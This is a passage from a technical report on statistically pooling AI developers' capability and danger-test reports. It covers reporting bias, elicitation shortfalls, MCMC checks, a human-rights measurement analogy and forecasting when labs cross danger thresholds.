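Several modest shortfalls can compound into a large one. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that if nine separate choices about a test each preserve 95% of a model's performance, only 63% remains, and if each preserves 90%, only 39% does. This assumes the effects are independent, and they acknowledge that in practice one choice can compensate for another. They also give rough figures from published comparisons, such as 53% of performance retained with a weaker scaffold and 69% without tools. The AI model also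 changed in each comparison, so these figures don't isolate the effect of elicitation.

### Incentives that point in opposite directions

A developer gains customers from a high score on a coding or mathematics benchmark, but a high score on a weapons test may oblige it to add safeguards or delay a launch. Even a developer that falsifies nothing therefore has a reason to try harder on commercial benchmarks than on weapons tests.

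The evidence is strongest on the commercial side. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) discusses Meta's Llama 4 and the FrontierMath benchmark. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released Llama 4 in 2025, later told an interviewer that the model's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. The two organizations kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model and publicized the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that it did train on them, but outsiders had to take its word. Epoch AI now runs newer versions of FrontierMath itself for its index, so developers can't choose the test conditions, but a developer that had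 seen the problems could still have an advantage.

Developers can inflate their scores without intending to deceive anyone. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six developers competing over 40 rounds on a set of benchmarks that grew from four to 13. The simulated developers compared their scores with their expectations, learned which skills the benchmarks rewarded, and shifted their spending towards those skills. Because the benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did, scores and customer satisfaction diverged. Keeping the benchmark questions private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues set many of the simulation's values by hand and present it as a source of hypotheses, so it shows that this can happen but not how strong the effect is in the real industry.

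The argument that developers understate their scores on danger tests rests mainly on their incentive to do so, and there are counterexamples. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them, and OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level. Some companies may also see an alarming hacking result as good publicity. An analyst should therefore allow for understatement without assuming a fixed amount for every lab.

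When labs have incentives to overstate commercial capabilities and understate dangerous ones, the resulting bias is hard to detect with a statistical model that splits capability into a general part and a domain-specific part. Suppose a lab's commercial scores are 0.3 too high and its danger scores are 0.3 too low. In the fitted model, the lab will appear strong in general but 0.6 weaker than expected in the dangerous domain. If every lab's scores are skewed this way, the danger tests will instead appear 0.6 harder relative to the commercial ones. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly without any bias in the reporting.

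An analyst could use models tested by both a developer and an outsider to check whether the gap between their scores depends on the type of test. For each model, the analyst would subtract the outsider's score from the developer's, then compare the average difference on commercial benchmarks with the average on danger tests. If the true averages were 0.3 and −0.3, and individual differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 11 pairs of scores for each type of test would give an 80% chance of detecting that the averages differ.

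The published pairs don't yet answer the question. Reuel and colleagues measured the size of the gaps between organizations' results, but not which organization's results were higher. They also found that only the developer had reported the result in 15.1% of cases for agentic benchmarks, which test long tasks with tools, 12.5% for general benchmarks, and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The low figure for safety is less reassuring than it looks, because outsiders usually can't run a developer's private weapons tests.

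### Adjusting for known differences

If labs aren't exchangeable because of something the analyst can observe, the analyst can include it in the model:

θᵢ = μ + βxᵢ + uᵢ

Here xᵢ is a known characteristic of lab i, such as the logarithm of its training computation, or 1 for open-weight developers and 0 for others. β is the effect of that characteristic, and uᵢ is the remaining difference for lab i. Each lab's estimate now moves towards the level expected for similar labs instead of the overall mean, and the analyst only has to assume that the uᵢ are exchangeable.

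With few labs, β is very uncertain. If two of four labs are open-weight and the variances are as before, the estimated difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.71, too large to detect most plausible gaps. The analyst can take a prior for β from general benchmarks, which cover far more models. But β will also reflect differences in reporting, such as the more aggressive benchmark training that Epoch AI suspects among open-weight developers.

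### Offsets that depend on capability

In the earlier model, the prior on reporting offsets was independent of capability. The analyst can instead give each lab's offset and capability a joint prior in which the two are correlated. A negative correlation means that stronger labs' reports tend to be lower relative to their capability, as they would if those labs hid alarming results or moved to harder tests without the analyst noticing.

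The table shows how much this matters for a lab whose reported capability is 1 unit above the average report. Capability, offset and sampling error each have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Correlation between offset and capability | Estimated capability above the mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| −0.8 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

The standard deviation was 0.5 before the report. With a correlation of −0.8, the analyst therefore learns almost nothing from the report, because a strong lab and an average one would publish similar results. From the reports alone, the analyst can see only how widely the published values are spread. Many combinations of capability, offset and correlation produce the same spread, so the analyst can't tell which row is right. The correlation has to come from outside tests or from the analyst's judgment.

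### Heavy-tailed priors

A normal distribution treats a lab far from the others as very unlikely, so it pulls that lab's estimate strongly toward the mean. A Student t distribution has heavier tails, which allow for an occasional extreme value, so it pulls the estimate for a lab that really is exceptional less. With three degrees of freedom and the same scale of 0.5, switching to the t distribution raises the estimate for a lab whose result is 0.5 above the mean only from 0.25 to 0.27. For a lab whose result is 2 above the mean, the estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

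The extreme value might instead be an error. Setup errors can have heavy tails too. In the cybersecurity audit, changes to answer extraction had a small median effect but moved one score by almost 80 points. If the analyst uses the heavy-tailed distribution for errors and the normal one for capability, the estimate for the same lab is 0.5 instead of 1.5. One surprising report isn't enough to tell which assumption is right. If both distributions have heavy tails, the posterior may have two peaks, one for an exceptional lab and one for a faulty test. An analyst should publish both peaks, because the average of 1.0 is a poor estimate in either case.

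### Outside tests

Only an independent measurement can reveal a bias that all the labs share. If an outside evaluator tests 25 of the labs' models with the same precision as the labs, the average difference between the two sets of results has a standard error of about 0.14, which is small enough to detect a shared understatement of 0.5.

The evaluator has to be good at elicitation, though, and outsiders often aren't. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of academic papers that test language models. Among the 746 that gave their test dates and used a model scored on Epoch AI's index, the median paper's model was 3.5 points behind the best one then available. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Specialist evaluators such as METR are presumably more careful than the typical academic researcher, but they have less time with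 a model than its developer does. If a developer understates capability by 0.5 and the evaluator understates it by 0.3, the developer's bias will look like 0.2.

Weak elicitation nearly always lowers a score, so the Bayesian model can include a shortfall that is never negative instead of an offset that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the shortfall follows the positive half of a normal distribution with a scale of 0.5, estimates rise by about 0.4 on average before any outside results come in. This is a sensible precaution for danger tests with private questions, where an AI is unlikely to have memorized the answers, but it will cause false alarms if the labs' testing was thorough. Taking the higher of the developer's and the outsider's results is simpler but less accurate, because if both had elicited the AI fully, chance alone would make the higher result 0.28 too high on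 average.

### A trend that came from an assumption

Labs' standards can also change over time, and correcting for that can create a trend that isn't real. Political scientists have argued about this problem in human rights reports for more than a decade.

Amnesty International and the US State Department publish annual reports on countries' human rights practices, and researchers convert them into ordered ratings, such as "frequent" or "some" torture. The average ratings hardly changed over 35 years. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argues that governments had improved while the monitors had become stricter, looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse. The State Department's report on Guatemala, for example, grew from 3,930 words in 1981 to 32,064 in 2001.

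Fariss tested this with a latent-variable model covering 9,267 combinations of country and year between 1949 and 2010. It combines eight ratings based on the annual reports with five yes-or-no records of extreme events, such as genocides and political executions. The probability that country i gets rating k in year t is

F(αₜₖ − βθᵢₜ) − F(αₜ,ₖ₋₁ − βθᵢₜ)

where F is the logistic curve, θ is respect for human rights, the α's are cutpoints and β is the rating's slope. This is nearly the same formula as the one for a developer's verdicts. A country's θ starts each year from its value the year before.

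Fariss fitted two versions. When all the cutpoints stayed fixed, average respect for human rights was flat. When the cutpoints of the eight report-based ratings could drift from year to year, while those of the five event records stayed fixed, respect declined until the late 1970s and then improved steadily. The drifting version also fitted better, scoring 53,706 on the deviance information criterion, compared with 55,027 for the fixed version. This criterion measures fit with a penalty for complexity, and lower scores are better.

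The formula shows that much depends on what the model holds fixed. If we add any amount c to every country's θ in one year and βc to that year's report-based cutpoints, all the predicted ratings stay the same. The annual reports can therefore show which countries did better in a given year, but hardly whether the world as a whole improved. The trend has to come almost entirely from the five event records.

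Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced every rating of lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got an identical improving trend. When they let all the indicators have a similar effect on the result, there was no improvement. In the paper's online appendix, they generated the random numbers in several ways, including one that kept each country's own mix of ratings, and the trend was similar every time. They also projected the scores to 2050 with random ratings for lesser violations. The projected scores improved strongly if mass killings repeated their pattern from 2001 to 2010, but not if the killings repeated their 1980s pattern.

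Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that the critics had misunderstood where the standard changes. They had focused on how academics turn reports into ratings, but the argument was about how monitors write the reports. Fariss also presented simulations and further latent-variable models in support of the original conclusion.

Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, tested the assumed change more directly. They trained 29 text-classification models on ten-year windows of old reports and their ratings, then used them to predict the ratings for 2012 to 2016. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30% as the training window moved closer to the present, and models trained on early reports predicted more lenient ratings than the actual ones. To check whether the raters had changed, they had people rating the 2015 reports also rate some from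 2005, with the dates removed. The new ratings showed no sign that raters had become stricter, so the change probably came from the monitors.

This supports Fariss's main premise, but the details don't match. In Fariss's model, the standards changed for killings and disappearances but not for political imprisonment. Arnon and colleagues found large changes for torture and political imprisonment and little change for killings and disappearances. Neither their test nor the better fit of the drifting version shows how much respect for human rights changed. The better fit shows that ratings of lesser abuses and records of mass killing diverged over time, which would happen if monitors became stricter, but also if governments stopped committing massacres and kept torturing people.

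A pooled model of AI developers has the same weakness. Suppose 80% of verdicts are "below the threshold" in two successive years. If the analyst assumes that developers' cutpoints stayed fixed, the model estimates no change in average capability. If the analyst assumes the cutpoints rose by 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.5, and if the analyst assumes developers became more cautious and lowered them by 0.5, it falls by 0.5. The verdicts fit all three assumptions equally well. The estimated trend therefore depends on which tests the analyst treated as fixed, and those may be old public benchmarks on which every strong model already scores near the top.

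Letting cutpoints move only when a developer publishes a revised framework would limit the problem, since each shift would have a documented cause. The analyst can also easily repeat the critics' experiment by replacing all the verdicts with random ones and fitting the model again. If the industry's trend looks the same, the verdicts were not contributing to it, and the analyst shouldn't cite them as evidence that capability is rising.

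## Fitting the model, checking it and forecasting threshold dates

Analysts usually start by testing the method on simulated reports, which can reveal many of a pooled model's faults before they use any real ones. They then fit the model to the real reports, check that the software has explored the whole posterior, and compare the model's predictions with what developers published. They forecast threshold dates last, because any earlier mistake will carry over into the forecast.

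### Recovering known capabilities

The analyst first simulates an industry by choosing true values for each lab's capability, offset, cutpoints and chance of omitting a report, then uses the measurement models to generate scores, ranges, verdicts and gaps. When the analyst fits the pooled model to these reports alone, its 90% intervals should contain the true capability in about 90% of simulations. Over 200 simulated industries, chance alone would typically shift that share by about 2 percentage points, so a result of 80% would mean something is wrong.

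*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) runs a test like this on mixed data. It draws abilities from a standard normal distribution and simulates two kinds of answer, probabilities and right-or-wrong results. In one version, about half the test-takers supply only probabilities and the rest only right-or-wrong results, which resembles, on a small scale, pooling scores with verdicts. The simulation assumes that both kinds of answer follow the same curve, so it can't show what happens if they follow different curves.

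Every recovery test checks the fitting only when the model's assumptions are true, so it is also worth simulating data that violate them. For example, suppose labs' reporting offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the analyst fits a model without offsets to 50-question scores like lab A's. The 90% intervals would then contain the true capability only a little over 60% of the time.

### Drawing from the posterior

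An analyst can calculate the posterior directly for one lab and one score. A pooled model may have hundreds of unknowns, which is too many to add up the probabilities of every combination of values. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids that sum by drawing a sequence of samples from the possible values, with more samples where the posterior is higher.

Suppose the chain for lab A's capability is at 0 and the software proposes a move to 0.5. The prior multiplied by the probability of 31 correct answers is about 3.8 times as high at 0.5 as at 0, so the chain moves. From 0.5, the software would accept a proposed move back to 0 only about 26% of the time (1/3.8). The software uses only these ratios, so it never has to calculate the constant that makes the posterior total one. After many steps, the share of draws above 1 estimates the chance that lab A is above the danger threshold.

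The draws are useful only if the chain has explored the whole posterior. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), which fits an item response model to AI data this way, monitors three standard diagnostics:

- R-hat compares the spread between separate chains with the spread within each one. It should be very close to 1.
- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chain's draws, which resemble their neighbors.
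- Divergences are steps on which the software failed to follow the posterior's shape, often because the plausible region had become very narrow. In a hierarchical model this tends to happen when τ, the spread between labs, is close to zero.

For its index, Epoch AI requires an R-hat of at most 1.01, an effective sample size of at least 400 for every parameter, and no divergences. These are sensible minimums for estimating an average, but small probabilities need more draws. With 400 independent draws, the estimate of lab A's 3% chance of being above the threshold would have a simulation error of almost 1 percentage point.

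A fit can pass all three checks and still miss a solution. The four-axis fit's ten runs split six to four between two solutions. If each chain had a 60% chance of reaching the more common one, four chains would all reach the same solution about 16% of the time, and R-hat would show no problem. With ten chains, the chance is under 1%. It helps to start the extra chains from widely separated values, because chains that start close together are more likely to reach the same solution.

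The diagnostics also don't show whether the data contributed anything. If lab D is unlinked to the other labs, the chains for its parameters may converge quickly and only reproduce the prior. The analyst can easily check for this by comparing the width of each posterior with that of its prior. Lab A's single score narrows the standard deviation of its offset only from 0.50 to 0.45, so any statement about that offset mostly reflects the analyst's assumption.

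### Small and clustered groups of AI models

Most software for item response theory was written for human exams, which have many test-takers and comparatively few questions. AI benchmarks usually have few test-takers and many questions, and the test-takers' abilities are often skewed or bunched into groups. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took question properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three common item response models, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions.

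The four methods were Markov chain Monte Carlo, marginal maximum likelihood, variational inference and a pseudo-Siamese network. Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method in educational testing, finds the question properties that make the answers most probable after averaging over an assumed distribution of ability. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that is adjusted to fit the posterior closely. The pseudo-Siamese network uses paired neural networks to estimate the abilities and the question properties.

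The classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual questions when there were few AI models or when abilities weren't normally distributed.

The first failure shouldn't affect someone pooling developers' reports, who has hundreds of reports to fit rather than millions of answers and can use Markov chain Monte Carlo. The second is more serious because a dangerous-capability domain may have reports on a dozen models, most of them from companies near the frontier. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives poor separation among the top models as one reason to doubt that benchmarks reflect true ability. A better estimation method can't make up for having so few models. The analyst should therefore run the recovery test with the actual number of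 labs, bunched as they seem to be, because a successful test on 100 evenly spread models would be little evidence that the method works in this case.

### Comparing predictions with reports

After fitting the model, the analyst uses posterior draws to simulate new sets of reports and compares them with the real ones. For lab A, the simulated scores average about 30.5 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real score was 31, but this agreement is very weak evidence for the model because the analyst used that score to fit it.

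A check reveals more when it compares features that the fit doesn't match automatically, such as the number of perfect scores, the share of omissions in each year, or the gap between developers' and outsiders' results. Epoch AI's index would fail on perfect scores because its beta distribution can't produce them. The four-axis fit has a milder fault. Actual scores landed near the middle of its predicted ranges too often, so the ranges were wider than necessary. This is better than ranges that are too narrow, but it would still make a threshold date look more uncertain than the data justify.

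### Leaving out a developer or a form of report

A stricter check is to remove one developer, fit the model to the others, and predict the missing reports, but this check is weak with only four labs. Under the variances used earlier for pooling (0.25 for differences between labs and 0.25 for luck on the test), the 90% prediction interval for the fourth lab's result extends about 1.3 units either side of the other three labs' average. If those three averaged 50% on a test, the interval would run from about 21% to 79%. If the analyst left out each of the four labs in turn, at least one result would fall outside its interval roughly a third of the time, even with a perfect model.

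An analyst can learn more by leaving out all reports of one form, such as verdicts, and predicting them from the rest. Lab A's score implies an 83% chance that a separate judgment, with a cutpoint of 1 and a noise of 0.5, would be "below the threshold". If 20 labs had scores like lab A's, the analyst would expect three or four verdicts of "above". If all 20 were "below", which has less than a 3% chance, the developers' cutpoints are probably higher than the analyst assumed. The test works only for verdicts based on evidence other than the published scores.

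Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone paper estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once and from benchmarks they had never reported. Estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher on average, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large, so the result isn't good evidence that developers were gaming or selectively reporting scores, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

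Leaving out whole sources is also a sensible check. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems and found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from a single program, METR's time horizons. By a standard index of concentration, the evidence was equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. The 52 measurements share tasks and methods, so a fault in the method could affect all of them, and removing one AI model at a time would not expose it.

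A trend can pass these tests and still fail as a forecast. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Removing any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded the trend. Leaving out old models shows whether the past trend depends on one of them, but not whether the next models will follow it. An analyst can test that only by fitting the statistical model to data up to some date and forecasting what came afterwards.

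### Detecting a change of pace

In the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI tested whether it could detect accelerations in AI capability, using both simulated and historical data. In a typical simulation, 600 AI models appear over ten years, and each is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rises in a straight line until a chosen date and then accelerates, while the benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. The researchers estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was steep enough relative to the slope before it.

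With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when every model sped up. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If the pace doubled in one of every five periods that an analyst monitors, and the method caught every doubling, only 40% of its alarms would be correct. Epoch AI recommends using the method to flag cases for further investigation, which seems right.

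On real data, the same procedure placed a bend in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the researchers' chosen cutoff of 2. Applying the cutoff strictly would have meant reporting no acceleration, although Epoch AI's later fits support a real one.

The paper's forecasting test used a straight line fitted to frontier models up to September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and every model that set a record in that period was a reasoning model. Epoch AI chose the cutoff because it fell just before reasoning models arrived, which made the test close to a worst case for a straight line. Even a small error in predicted capability can shift the forecast date for reaching a threshold by several months.

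These tests used far more data than is available for a dangerous-capability domain. Four labs that each release two models a year produce eight models a year, compared with 60 in the simulation. With so few models, an analyst shouldn't expect to notice a doubling of pace within a few months, but can find out how long it would take by repeating the simulation with eight models a year.

### A threshold date for lab A

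Lab A's latest model has an estimated capability of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.28. Its pooled slope is 1.2 units a year with a standard deviation of 0.45. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the chance that the lab is above a threshold T after t years is

P(above T) = Φ((0.45 + 1.2t − T) / √(0.28² + 0.45²t²))

For a threshold of 1 and t of one year, the expected capability is 1.65 and the standard deviation is √(0.078 + 0.203), or 0.53. The expected capability is 1.23 standard deviations above the threshold, so the probability that capability is above the threshold at that time is about 89%.

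That figure assumes lab A's reports have no offset. Adding an offset uncertainty of 0.5 raises the standard deviation to 0.73 and lowers the probability to about 81%. Refitting the model with the offset included also lowers lab A's level to 0.37 and gives a probability of 80%.

To get a date, the analyst finds when the probability passes 10%, 50% and 90%:

| Model | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
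| No reporting offset | 2 months | 5.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Refitted with an offset of standard deviation 0.5 | already passed | 6 months | 16.5 months |

The offset barely changes the median date but widens the range on both sides. An announcement that lab A will cross the threshold "in about six months" would fit both rows, so it wouldn't show this difference. The mean date isn't a usable summary because a small part of the posterior has a slope near or below zero, and in those cases the lab crosses extremely late or never.

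Even 89% is a little too high, because the errors in the level and the slope aren't independent. The analyst used the score of 31 to estimate both, so if lab A was lucky on that test, both estimates are too high. A correlation of 0.4 between the errors would lower the probability from 89% to 85%. The calculation also treats progress as a straight line. Adding the random steps from the earlier trajectory model, with σ at 0.4, would lower it from 89% to 84%. Posterior draws already include the correlation, so an analyst who has them can extend each draw's level along its own slope and count how many are above the threshold.

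The assumption that the recent pace will continue is harder to deal with. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A seven-month lead is longer than the 5.5 months to lab A's middle date. Some benchmark results describe an earlier internal checkpoint of the same model, which was close to GPT-5.5, so an analyst who merged the two versions would have seen a smaller jump.

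There is too little public data to forecast threshold dates from training computation, which might seem a better basis than the calendar because it is one of the causes of progress. Only seven of Costa's 62 systems had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, and the closed models of 2026 had no computation estimates.

### Where the threshold sits on the scale

So far we have set the danger threshold at exactly 1, but developers define their thresholds in words, so in practice an analyst could only estimate its position. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, lab A's chance of being above the threshold in a year falls from 89% to 81%, the same as with uncertainty in the offset. With both uncertainties, the chance is 77%.

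Each lab has its own offset, but the threshold is the same for all of them. If the threshold's true position is 0.5, lab A's chance of being above it today is 43% instead of 3%, and lab B's is 36% instead of 4%. Expert judgments on particular models would reduce the uncertainty about the threshold, but testing more labs would not. If specialists agreed that a model with a capability of 0.6 was below the threshold and one at 1.6 was above it, and every position in between seemed equally likely, the standard deviation of its position would fall to 0.29.

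An analyst should also tie a threshold to a specified test score or to named reference models, rather than to a fixed number on a public index. Epoch AI says absolute values on its index are meaningless by themselves. It may change the two models that anchor the scale, and a model's value can shift when new data arrive about other models. A threshold tied to a score or to reference models moves with the scale, and the analyst can recalculate its position in every posterior draw.

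New versions of a test can stretch the scale as well as shift it. Costa compared seven AI models' results on two versions of METR's time-horizon test and found that a given difference, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about 21% larger on the new version than on the old (95% interval 2% to 39%). An analyst who joined the two series without correcting for this could mistake a change in the test for faster progress. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would require about 31 models tested on both versions.

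### Sensitivity results to demand

A single probability for lab A depends on choices that the reports can't settle. Anyone reading a pooled estimate should therefore ask how the answer changes when the analyst varies them. For the invented labs, the results are:

| Assumption | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission parameter γ | −0.5 to 0.5 | Lab D above the threshold today: 5% to 29% |
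| Standard deviation of the offset prior | 0, 0.5 and 1 | Lab A above it in a year: 89%, 80% and 70% |
| Lab C's verdict cutpoint | 0.5 to 1.5 | Lab C above it today: 1% to 9% |
| Trend shape | pace halves or doubles from today | Lab A above it in a year: 54% to over 99% |
| Position of the threshold | 1.5 to 0.5 | Lab A above it in a year: 61% to 98% |

The trend matters most for lab A and the omission parameter matters most for lab D, so calling the results "robust" overall would be of little use. The reader needs the range for each lab and for each date that might affect a decision.

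Changing one assumption at a time also understates the uncertainty. If the pace halves, the offset prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is at 1.5, lab A has a 22% chance of being above the threshold in a year, but any one of these changes alone leaves the chance at 54% or higher. An analyst who can defend probabilities for the different assumptions should use them to average the results, and publish the separate results alongside the average. If nobody can defend such probabilities, publishing only the separate results is more honest than giving a single figure.

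Costa also asks forecasters to decide in advance how a forecast will be tested. For a pooled model, this would mean publishing the code, the list of expected reports and the predicted dates before the next system cards come out. One lab crossing early or late would prove little, but after a few dozen dated predictions, readers could check whether events with a stated chance of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Many of those predictions would have to be about scores and verdicts, because nobody can observe when a lab's true capability crosses the threshold.
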